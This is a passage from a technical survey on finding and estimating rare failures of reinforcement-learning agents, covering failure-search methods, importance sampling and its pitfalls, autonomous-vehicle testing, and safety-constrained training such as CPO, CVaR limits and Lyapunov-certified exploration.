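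Until recently, testers usually had to adapt each method to their own simulator. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that works with Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The tool wraps the two operations that these environments share, resetting an episode and advancing it by one step, so that testers can insert code before and after each. They can use this code to change a starting position, distort an observation or record a failure. The tool has two limits that matter when failures are rare and episodes are slow. It does not yet run tests in parallel, and Gross, Mazouni and colleagues have not studied it with separate simulators such as Carla, which is common in research on driverless cars.

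Gross and colleagues tested a well-trained, publicly available policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fixed the terrain and varied only the horizontal and vertical forces on the craft at the start. Random testing, an evolutionary search and a fuzzer based on MDPFuzz found failures in different places. The evolutionary search and the fuzzer concentrated on particular clusters, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the initial force pushed the craft down and to the right. Because the methods' results differed even with two inputs, a tester should not expect any one of them to show where all the failures are for a driving agent whose tracks take 12 numbers to describe.

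Developers often object that the search found a situation no agent could have handled. Gross and colleagues addressed this objection using starting positions from which a policy had balanced a pole on a moving cart. They made these positions easier by bringing the pole closer to upright, and the policy then failed in more than 100 cases. Because the policy had succeeded from the harder positions, these failures show a fault in the policy, and the tester needs no separate proof that success was possible.

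### Choosing a search

The choice of search method depends mostly on what the tester has available. Corso and colleagues compare the main families of methods by what each requires of the simulator, and the table combines their comparison with lessons from the experiments above.

| What the tester has | Search that suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records of failures by earlier versions of the agent | Replay first, then a failure predictor | Misses failures unlike the earlier ones |
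| A score for how dangerous each run was | Optimization, evolutionary search or fuzzing | Struggles when it must choose a disturbance at every step of a long episode |
| A simulator that can return to an earlier state | Path planning | Handles long episodes and uncontrolled randomness badly |
| A model of how likely each disturbance is | Adaptive stress testing | Can settle on one local failure, and depends on the model |
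| An agent that people may attack | Trained opponent | Takes much computation and tends to find variants of one attack |

Path planning here means building a tree of states the system can reach and extending it towards a failure. It saves time by reusing the early part of each run, but it has to reproduce that part exactly. Reinforcement learning handles randomness and long episodes better, and it needs only a simulator that can start an episode and step forward. But it may take many runs, and its training can be unstable.

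If the tester can measure how close a run came to failing (its miss distance), the search should normally use that measure. Lee and colleagues note that a good miss distance can greatly speed up the search. A failure predictor is most useful where no such measure exists and the developers have kept their training records. Developers who may want a predictor later should save the initial condition, noise setting and outcome of every training episode, because they cannot recover these afterwards.

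The choice of search method can also depend on how much computation is available. Training the cyclic attacker took up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and in the nine-round experiment the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences. Replay needs only enough to rerun the recorded failures. It makes sense as a first step, but not as the only one, because it has missed failures that other methods found.

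### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found one in an unsafe agent. Replay found a fall in four of the five humanoids tested, all of which could fall. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a new humanoid can fall. If replay works equally well on it, finding no fall lowers that chance to about 17%. On driving, replay found no crashes for any of the five agents, although all five could crash, so a search with no crashes would not have been evidence of safety. The detection rate on one task does not apply to another, and five agents are too few to establish the rate even for one task.

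The length of the search matters too. At the poses the predictor picked, the median humanoid still survived about 32 runs in 33. A search of 33 runs would have had a 36% chance of finding no falls, and cutting that chance to 5% would have taken about 100 runs. This calculation assumes that the predictor ranks poses as well for the new agent as it did for the old ones, which a search that finds no falls cannot confirm.

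A predictor can also underestimate the risk of some types of failure. Suppose one type of crash occurs only on tracks that the predictor ranks outside the most dangerous 1%. The search runs the top-ranked of 1,000 random tracks, so it will choose a track from outside that 1% about once in 23,000 runs. With 10,000 candidates, it will practically never do so. Uesato and colleagues partly guarded against this on the humanoid by using a predictor that gives higher estimates for poses unlike any in its training data. Testers can also reserve part of the budget for random episodes, which reach each type of failure as often as it occurs in operation.

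Repeatedly finding the same failure is one sign of a weak search. Most of the attackers trained against KataGo found some variant of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack when they started from an early attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. Testers can also restart a search from different points, or use what Gross and colleagues call quality-diversity methods, which look for varied failures as well as severe ones.

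Another sign is that searching more candidates still produces better results. When Uesato and colleagues raised the number of candidates per run from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000, the median search for a driving failure fell from 23 episodes to 5 and then 3. On the humanoid, raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 100,000 reduced the median from 173 episodes to 33 and then 11. The predictor's highest rankings were evidently informative, and the smaller searches had not made full use of them. A tester who found nothing with the smallest search would have had good reason to try a larger one.

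An attacker's win rate can level off because the attacker has reached its own limit, so a plateau is weak evidence of how secure the target is. This happened to one of the attackers trained against the nine-round version of KataGo. Its win rate levelled off at 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, but another attacker won 42% of its games against the same version when KataGo examined 16 times as many.

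Some testers instead measure coverage, which is how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances or states. Corso and colleagues describe a measure based on the distance from each point of a grid to the nearest test, and a rule that ends testing when further tests barely increase coverage. The rule is useful when the system can reach only part of the state space, because coverage will then never approach 100%. But a grid with ten values for each of the 12 numbers that describe a driving track has a trillion points. Only a much coarser grid is practical, and a narrow region of failures can fit between its points.

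A more direct check is to run the same search on agents known to fail, such as earlier versions or copies with a deliberate fault. If the search misses those failures, finding none in the finished agent is only weak evidence that it rarely fails. Finding them quickly is evidence that the search can detect failures of that kind, but not kinds that were absent from the test agents.

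## Estimating a failure probability from a targeted search

A failure predictor can quickly find situations that make an agent fail, but the search does not show how often the agent fails in operation, because the testers picked the situations for being dangerous. With importance sampling, the tester still runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation, but corrects for this by giving each failure in them proportionally less weight.

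### Weighting each failure

Let d(x) be the probability of initial condition x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be the agent's true chance of failing from x, which a failure predictor tries to estimate. After n episodes, the estimate of the failure probability p is

p̂ = (1/n) × (w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ), with w(x) = d(x)/q(x),

where c is 1 if the episode failed and 0 otherwise. If a situation is 50 times as common in the test as in operation, each failure in it counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

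This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average over many repetitions of the whole test. The average contribution of a single episode is

Σ q(x) × [d(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ d(x) f(x) = p.

Because q(x) cancels, the result holds for any test distribution in which q(x) is above zero wherever the agent can fail in operation. This condition is needed because weighting cannot account for failures in situations that the tester never runs.

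### Where to spend the tests

The choice of test distribution q doesn't change the estimate's average, but it does change its variance, which measures how much the estimate scatters from one repetition to the next. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to d(x) × √f(x). The variance of one weighted result is Σ d(x)² f(x)/q(x) − p², and only the sum depends on q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least (Σ d(x)√f(x))², and the square-root rule reaches that minimum. Because √f is almost exactly the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no outcome, the rule assigns more tests to situations that are common or whose results are noisy.

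Suppose an agent fails once in a million episodes in 99% of situations, and once in a hundred in the other 1%. Its overall failure probability is then about one in 9,900. Under the rule, the number of tests for each group is proportional to its share of situations times the square root of its failure rate. This gives 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for the ordinary situations and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the dangerous ones, so about half the tests should go to the dangerous 1%. Compared with sampling situations at their natural frequency, this reduces the variance per test about 26-fold, from about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.95 × 10⁻⁶. To get a standard error of 10% of the failure probability, the tester needs about 39,000 episodes instead of 990,000.

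Concentrating the tests further on the dangerous situations would be a mistake. If the tester chose situations in proportion to d(x) × f(x), without the square root, 99% of the tests would go to the dangerous 1%, and the variance would be exactly the same as in random testing. The few tests of ordinary situations would rarely produce a failure, but each such failure would count as 101, adding enough variance to cancel the gain.

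The square root disappears if the tester controls all the randomness in an episode. Each situation then either always fails or never does, so f(x) is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The ideal test would run only failing situations, in proportion to how often they occur. Every result would have the same weight, p, so a single episode would give the exact answer. The tester would already have to know p to set up this test, so practical methods only approximate it.

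How much a targeted search helps depends on how concentrated the failures are. For the can-collecting robot, low-battery starts are about twenty times as likely to end in failure as high-battery ones, but each kind accounts for about half of the failures, so the best allocation reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.4.

### Estimates for the driving and humanoid agents

In the 2018 experiments, Uesato and colleagues replaced the unknown f with their failure predictor, which was trained on weaker versions of the agent. They drew an initial condition from the operating conditions, accepted it with a probability equal to the square root of the prediction, and ran the agent only on accepted conditions. This requires a way to sample from d(x) but no formula for it. If the predictor overestimates every risk by the same factor, the weights cancel the error. Mistakes about which situations are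 riskier do not bias the estimate either, but they increase its variance.

The researchers counted an estimate as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true failure probability, and asked how many episodes each method needed to succeed 95% of the time.

| Agent | With the failure predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 episodes | 11,000 episodes |
| Humanoid | 15,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |

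Random testing of the humanoid takes 510,000 episodes because the tester has to see at least two falls to estimate the failure probability within a factor of three. That is nearly twice as many episodes as training the agent took, while the predictor-guided estimate took about 5% as many as training. A factor of three is still a loose standard. The humanoid falls about once in 110,000 episodes, so any estimate between one fall in 330,000 and one in 37,000 would pass.

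Even rough estimates can help developers decide which version of an agent to release. The researchers compared 50 versions of a humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. After about 500,000 episodes, random testing had found no falls for 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those. The predictor-guided estimates quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

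To find the true failure probabilities and check their estimates against them, the researchers ran 5 million random episodes of the driving agent and 20 million of the humanoid. At the speed they report, the humanoid runs would take about 19 months on one processor, and they amount to more than 70 times the agent's training. Nobody could run this many episodes on a real robot, and a user who could would not need importance sampling. An ordinary user has only the estimate and can judge its accuracy only from the data used to compute it.

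### Estimates that are far too low and look precise

Testers usually judge an estimate by its standard error, which they calculate from the scatter of the weighted results. Arief and colleagues show that this check can be very unreliable when the tests miss one of the ways a system can fail. In their example, a system has a single random input X, which follows the standard normal distribution, and it fails if X is too far from zero in either direction.

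Suppose the system fails when X is above 4 or below −3. The tester knows only about the failures above 4 and draws test inputs from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half the tests fail, and each failure gets the weight e^(8−4x). The weighted average settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is the chance that X exceeds 4. But the chance that X is below −3 is 1.35 × 10⁻³, so the true failure probability is about 1.38 × 10⁻³, or 44 times the estimate.

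The tester could not tell from the test results that the estimate is wrong. After 10,000 tests, the standard error is about 2% of the estimate, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. A million tests would narrow the interval, but it would still be around the wrong value.

The estimate is still unbiased, because the test distribution gives inputs below −3 a positive probability. One test in 780 billion lands there, and its failure counts as at least 485 million failures. If many testers repeated the 10,000-test experiment, about one in 78 million would get such a failure and report a "probability" above 48,000. These rare results raise the average estimate to the true value, but practically every tester gets an estimate 44 times too low.

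The same thing happens with methods engineers use. The cross-entropy method starts with an easier definition of failure, fits a simple distribution to the inputs that meet it, draws new inputs from that distribution, and gradually tightens the definition. Arief and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution on a two-dimensional problem with two separate clusters of likely failures. The distribution covered only one cluster, and the estimate was about 50% too low, even though its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two bell-shaped distributions worked well, but in a real problem the tester does not know in advance how many clusters there are.

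Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found this problem in a simple task where a controller had to keep a pendulum upright against random pushes. The pendulum could fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54% below the true failure probability, with a spread of only 5 percentage points.

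Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the possible failures well, because the variance would have been very large if the tests had badly undersampled any of them. This conclusion is reasonable for their experiments, because they repeated the estimate many times and compared the results with millions of random episodes. A user with a single estimate cannot rely on this argument, because the measured variance can be small even when the true variance is enormous, as in the two-tailed example.

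### Safeguards and what they can detect

The simplest safeguard is to make some of the tests ordinary random draws. If a tenth of them are ordinary, no failure can have a weight above ten, which rules out the enormous weights of the two-tailed example. Of 10,000 draws, 1,000 would be ordinary, and there is a 74% chance that at least one of those would fall below −3. A single such failure would raise the estimate from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³. The standard error would also jump, alerting the tester to the problem. In the other 26% of cases, the estimate would remain far too low and look as precise as before. Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes about 2,200 ordinary draws.

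Ordinary tests reveal large omissions more easily than moderate ones. Suppose the system fails below −4 instead of −3, so that both tails are equally likely. If the search misses one tail, its estimate is half the true failure probability, but 1,000 ordinary draws have only a 3% chance of revealing the mistake. By the rule of three, bounding the probability of the missed failures at ε takes about 3/ε ordinary tests, as many as it would take to bound the whole failure probability by random testing alone. Importance sampling therefore saves tests only if the tester has some other reason to believe the search covers the main ways to fail.

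Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing and the predictor-guided estimate side by side. The tester uses the random-testing result if it includes at least several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It would work well in the original two-tailed example, where 10,000 random tests would produce about 14 failures. It would help little with the humanoid, because 15,000 random episodes have an 87% chance of producing no falls, in which case the tester would use the guided estimate without having checked it.

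Testers can also run several independent searches, but repeating one method with new random numbers is not enough. In the ten pendulum trials, the method gave consistent but wrong answers. Suppose that left and right falls are equally likely, and that one search finds only left falls while another finds only right falls. Both will report half the true probability, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Testers should therefore compare the failures that the searches found as well as the estimates. They should also vary the method, its starting point and the data behind the predictor, although even different searches can miss the same failures.

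Arief and colleagues also propose a way to turn samples like these into a proven upper bound on the failure probability, but it requires further assumptions about the shape of the failure region.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting, also called subset simulation, avoids weights altogether. It requires a score for how close each episode came to failing, such as the lowest height that the humanoid's head reached. Suppose that one episode in ten drops below a first height, one in ten of those drops below a second, and so on through five heights, the last of which counts as a fall. The failure probability is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the tester can estimate each of the five factors from common events:

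1. Run 1,000 random episodes and keep those that drop below the first height.
2. Make small random changes to the disturbances in the kept episodes and run them again. Keep a changed episode only if it still drops below the first height, and continue until there are 1,000 such episodes.
3. Measure what share of these also drop below the second height, and keep those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining heights, then multiply the five shares.

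If the 1,000 episodes at each stage were independent, 5,000 episodes in all would give a relative standard error of about 21%. Random testing would need about 2.2 million episodes for the same accuracy. In practice, the changed episodes resemble the ones they came from, so the tester needs more than 5,000.

This resemblance can also hide failures. If every episode that passes the first height involves a forward stumble, the changed versions will mostly be forward stumbles too, and the estimate may leave out backward falls. Splitting's estimate was 30–40% too low on the problem where the simple cross-entropy method's was 50% too low. Arief and colleagues note that splitting has been proved to be unbiased and, under ideal sampling, close to the best possible efficiency. They know of no such efficiency result for the version that people use, which has to alter earlier episodes.

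### Long episodes and expensive simulators

Importance sampling becomes harder when the tester controls a disturbance at every step, because an episode's weight is then a product with one factor per step. If a test makes each of 200 disturbances 10% more likely than in operation, the episode's weight is 1/1.1²⁰⁰, or about one in 190 million. Small per-step differences between episodes also multiply, so a few episodes can dominate the average.

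Delecki and colleagues address this with a neural network that chooses the distribution of each disturbance from the current state. For the pendulum, the network learns to push in whichever direction the pendulum already leans, so it produces both kinds of fall. During training, they replace the yes-or-no failure signal with a smooth curve so that the network also learns from near misses. The final estimate still uses the original definition of failure.

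The experiments compared four methods on four simulated systems, with 50,000 episodes per trial. The table gives the average error over ten trials, with the spread after the ± sign. The policy-gradient method is an earlier approach that uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances.

| System | Random testing | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | State-dependent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
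| Pendulum | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −41% ± 28 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −26% ± 55 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −91% ± 10 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | −91% ± 45 | +6% ± 10 |

Estimates from random testing vary widely because 50,000 episodes contain only one to three failures on average. The new method did best on all four systems, including the F-16, where it had to choose six disturbances at each of 200 steps. But the failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000, high enough for the researchers to check the estimates with 10 million random episodes. The results do not show how the method would perform at a failure probability of one in a billion, where such a check is impractical.

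*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for systems that are slow to run but have few input variables. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the chance of failure at every input and the uncertainty of each prediction. Some of the next tests explore uncertain areas, some sharpen the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and some sample the predicted failure region. The method then estimates the failure probability from the model, which takes almost no compute to run.

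They applied this method to a neural network that detects runways in images, varying the aircraft's distance from the runway and its approach angle. Engineers were using the method to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. Unlike the usual cross-entropy method, it works well with yes-or-no results. However, the time needed to fit the method's model grows with the cube of the number of tests, and the model, and therefore the estimate, may miss a small failure region that no test has reached.

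### Testing cars in dangerous traffic

In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that applied importance sampling to self-driving cars in traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method can reduce the required test miles by 99.99%, from 100 million to 10,000, for example. The team tested real cars on closed tracks in Michigan, surrounding them with virtual vehicles that could behave dangerously without hurting anyone.

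Most of the time, the virtual vehicles follow a statistical model of human driving. At critical moments, the tester makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely by choosing each manoeuvre in proportion to its natural probability times the chance that a crash follows. Suppose a driver in the next lane would naturally cut in once in 1,000 such moments, and that a crash follows 5% of the time after a cut-in and once in 100,000 times otherwise. In the test, the virtual driver cuts in 83% of the time, and each cut-in has a weight of 0.0012. The rule has no square root because the tester also controls the traffic at every later step, so little randomness remains.

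To apply this rule, the tester needs to know how likely a crash is after each manoeuvre, but crashes are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate this efficiently. The team's solution, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uneventful moments from the training episodes and joins the critical ones together, so the learner can connect a crash to the few manoeuvres that led to it.

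The method can still miss failures. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Feng's group, explains that testers estimate the chance of a crash using a surrogate, a driving model that stands in for the car under test. If the real car is unsafe in a situation that the surrogate handles well, the test will rarely create that situation and may underestimate the crash rate. Yang, Bai and colleagues therefore combine several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than the earlier method. Combining surrogates cannot help with a weakness that none of them share.

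Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used importance sampling to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which the developers then fixed. The crash estimate is little evidence of the method's accuracy for a good driver, because Autoware crashed so often that random simulated driving would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car that crashed as rarely as a human would need about 33 million miles, and the method becomes essential only at such low crash rates.

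Importance sampling reduces sampling error but not the gap between simulation and reality that He and colleagues warn about. If real drivers cut in twice as often as drivers in the simulator's model of normal driving, and every crash follows a cut-in, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate, however many miles the tester simulates.

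## Training an agent under safety constraints

Developers can build a safety limit into training so that the agent learns its task within that limit. Most methods estimate harm from the agent's training runs and adjust the policy when the estimate exceeds the limit. These methods work with large networks and agents with complicated bodies, but the training runs provide almost no information about rare failures. Other methods learn a model of the environment, bound the model's errors, and let the agent try only actions that are safe for any error within those bounds. These methods can rule out failures, but only on small, well-behaved systems.

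### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with a second signal, the cost, which the agent receives alongside the reward. The developers set a limit d, and the training problem becomes

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, base their overview of the field on this formulation.

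Suppose the can-collecting robot receives a cost of 1 when its battery goes flat, so its expected cost equals its probability of failure. Starting from a high battery, the bold policy fails once in 1,000 episodes. If the developers set the limit d to 0.0005, the best mixture of the bold and cautious policies searches on a low battery half the time. This mixture strands the robot once in 2,000 episodes and has an expected return of 3.90, compared with 3.80 for the cautious policy. An agent that gains reward by taking risks will fail as often as the limit allows.

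Many methods also discount the cost, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.995, a failure at step 1,000 counts about 1/150 as much as a failure at the start. An agent that fails often, but late in the episode, can therefore meet a limit on discounted cost.

If there are few states and the developers know the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. For neural networks, developers often use a Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the excess cost from the reward. After each batch of episodes, the method raises λ if the estimated cost is above the limit d and lowers it if below. The agent can exceed the limit for much of training while λ is still too low.

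### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit, including the early ones. Each update of their method, CPO, starts from the current policy π_k and looks for a new policy π that

- has the highest estimated reward;
- keeps the estimated cost, J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ), at or below d;
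- differs from π_k by at most a small amount δ, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities.

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The expectation uses the new policy's actions but the states that the old policy visited, so the update needs no runs of the new policy. This makes the estimate slightly wrong, because the new policy will visit different states. The theorem bounds the error:

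J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses every action after it.

The bound is very loose at the experiments' settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,600 × ε. If ε is 0.01, the cost may exceed the limit by 56, while the limits in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. When each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound rules out nothing once ε is above about 0.035.

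The theorem also describes an update that nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The practical algorithm differs from it in several ways:

1. It replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
2. It estimates all of these from a batch of runs. For the humanoid, a batch was 50,000 steps, or about 50 full-length episodes.
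3. It shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost meets the constraint.
4. If no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, it ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.
5. In most of the experiments, it adds a safety margin to the cost, equal to a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps.

Achiam and colleagues added the margin because of these approximations. The theorem explains why the method should roughly work, but it is not a guarantee for the agents the method produces.

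In the CPO experiments, simulated agents had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest tasks. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. On one task, a four-legged robot seemed to have settled within the limit, but its cost rose sharply when it learned to run. These costs occurred often enough to measure in every batch.

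### How often trained agents exceed their limits

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps and generally repeated each run ten times. The table gives the share of tasks on which the final agents' average cost was below the limit of 25.

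| Method | How it treats cost | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Penalty that adjusts to the excess cost | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| FOCOPS | Small constrained updates, similar to CPO | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| PPO-PID | Lagrangian with a more responsive penalty | 100% | 50% | 88% |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 75% | 62% | 38% |
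| PPO-Cost | Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPO-Sauté | Agent observes its remaining allowance | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 25% | 12% | 0% |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 of the 24 cases, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. Final costs also don't reflect violations during training. Of the four methods tracked on a humanoid task with a speed limit, all except FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training before ending within it. Agents that learned from camera images did not reliably stay within the limit. These results matter more for an agent that learns on a real machine, where violations during training do damage, than for one that trains in simulation.

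The reliability of such a comparison also depends on the number of training runs. With three runs, the 95% interval around a method's score extended about 40% of the average in either direction, and with five it extended 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, but later runs gave different ones.

"Safe" in this benchmark refers to an average over 128 test episodes, so many single episodes may exceed the limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports results by episode for a simulated car trained with PPO-Lagrangian. The car exceeded its limit in 20.8% of 1,200 episodes, and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%.

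### Why the constraint misses rare failures

A limit of 0.01 on a yes-or-no failure permits one failure in every hundred episodes. That may be acceptable for a robot that drops a parcel, but not for one that works beside people. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that positive limits suit costs such as battery use and wear but are the wrong objective when any cost means a catastrophe.

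Setting a much lower limit does not solve the problem, because the algorithm has to estimate the failure rate from its own runs. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 episodes, the policy fails at exactly that rate, and each update uses 1,000 episodes. About 99% of batches will contain no failures. In the other 1%, a single failure puts the estimate at 100 times the limit, and the algorithm will cut back sharply on behaviour that was acceptable. A policy that fails ten times as often as the limit allows would still produce no failures in about 90% of batches. After such a batch, the algorithm has no evidence of a violation and goes on increasing the reward, possibly by making the agent less safe.

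A limit of zero has the same weakness, since a batch with no failures looks the same whether failures are rare or impossible. It also makes training harder. In a Lagrangian method, λ can never fall, because the cost can never be below the limit. Wagner and colleagues show that CPO can also get stuck. In their example, the agent can earn the full reward only by passing through a state where one action is safe and another is dangerous. CPO reduces the cost by avoiding that state, so the agent never learns to pass through it safely.

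Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. They prove that it converges to zero cost and the best reward available at zero cost if the problem is finite, a zero-cost policy exists and each update is exact. For the neural-network version, they prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost if the cost gradient is not zero, and does not lower the reward if the cost-reducing direction does not conflict with the reward gradient. A batch without failures usually provides no cost gradient.

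Developers can make the signal stronger by attaching the cost to a more common event that always comes before the failure. For example, a humanoid cannot fall without first tilting past a certain angle, which developers can measure. If it tilts that far in at most one episode in 1,000, it falls in at most one in 1,000. To claim a lower rate of falls, they must also estimate how often a tilt becomes a fall.

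### Limits on the worst episodes

An average can also hide how bad the worst episodes are. In an example from *BCPPO* (2026), a policy has zero cost in 95% of episodes and a large cost L in the rest. If the average cost is limited to 25, L could be as high as 500.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 10%, a tester can run 100 episodes and average the ten highest costs. If this average is at most 25, no more than about 10% of episodes can cost more than 25. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method that uses the mean and variance of the cost to limit the share of costly episodes. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, then by Cantelli's inequality at most 10% of episodes can cost 25 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution.

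Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested agents trained with five standard algorithms that limit only the average cost per episode. The agents steered simulated robots among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. Their CVaR, the average cost over the worst 10% of episodes, was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On one task, CPO met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. CPO also earned a return of only 2.9, while three other algorithms earned returns of about 25 but exceeded the cost limit even on average.

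The researchers then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on this task, two of them based on CVaR. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. Results were much better on walking and running tasks with a speed limit, where a controller with a CVaR penalty kept the worst-tenth cost within the limit in every training run on three of four tasks. But a version that penalized only the average cost did equally well on both tasks where the researchers tried it, so the CVaR penalty may not explain the success. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a low CVaR is achievable when the agent can often find episodes that are both safe and well rewarded.

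CVaR adds nothing to a limit on the failure probability when each episode either fails or doesn't. If a failure costs 1, a success costs 0, and the agent fails with probability p below 10%, the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is p/0.1. Limiting that average to 0.01 is the same as limiting p to 0.001. An algorithm that concentrated on the worst one in 100,000 episodes would need several times 100,000 episodes for each estimate. CVaR is therefore useful for costs that vary in severity and are bad in a few per cent of episodes, but it does not make rare catastrophes easier to learn from.

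### Learning inside a region that the model certifies

An engineer with a model of how a machine responds to each action can work out which states are safe without waiting for failures. But models are approximate, and *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) warns that a safe region computed from such a model can contain unsafe states. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that allows for the model's errors and improves the policy as data arrive.

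In their setting, safety means being able to return to a goal state, such as a pole standing upright. A region of attraction is a set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to the goal without leaving the set. They find such a region with a Lyapunov function v, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from every state where v is at most c, apart from the goal itself, those states form a region of attraction, much as a ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom if it loses height at every step.

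The engineers start with a rough model of the dynamics. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, learns the difference between the rough model and the real system. From it, the method computes the highest plausible value of v after the next step. It does this at every point of a grid and checks that

highest plausible v after the step < v now − Lτ.

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how much the change in v can differ between nearby states. The margin Lτ therefore covers the states between grid points. Suppose v is 1.00 at some grid point, the model predicts 0.90 after the next step with an error of at most 0.04, and the margin is 0.03. The point passes because the highest possible next value, 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94, is below 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. If the error could be as large as 0.10, the point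 would fail, perhaps only because the model has too little data there.

The method repeats the following steps:

1. Improve the policy using the model, with a penalty for breaking the condition on v.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with v at most c passes the check. These states form the current safe region.
3. Among the actions that would keep the system inside the region even in the worst plausible case, choose one whose result is especially uncertain.
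4. Drive the system there with the current policy, try the action, and add the result to the model.

New data reduce the uncertainty, so more grid points pass and the region can grow. If a new policy has a smaller region, the engineers can go back to the previous policy.

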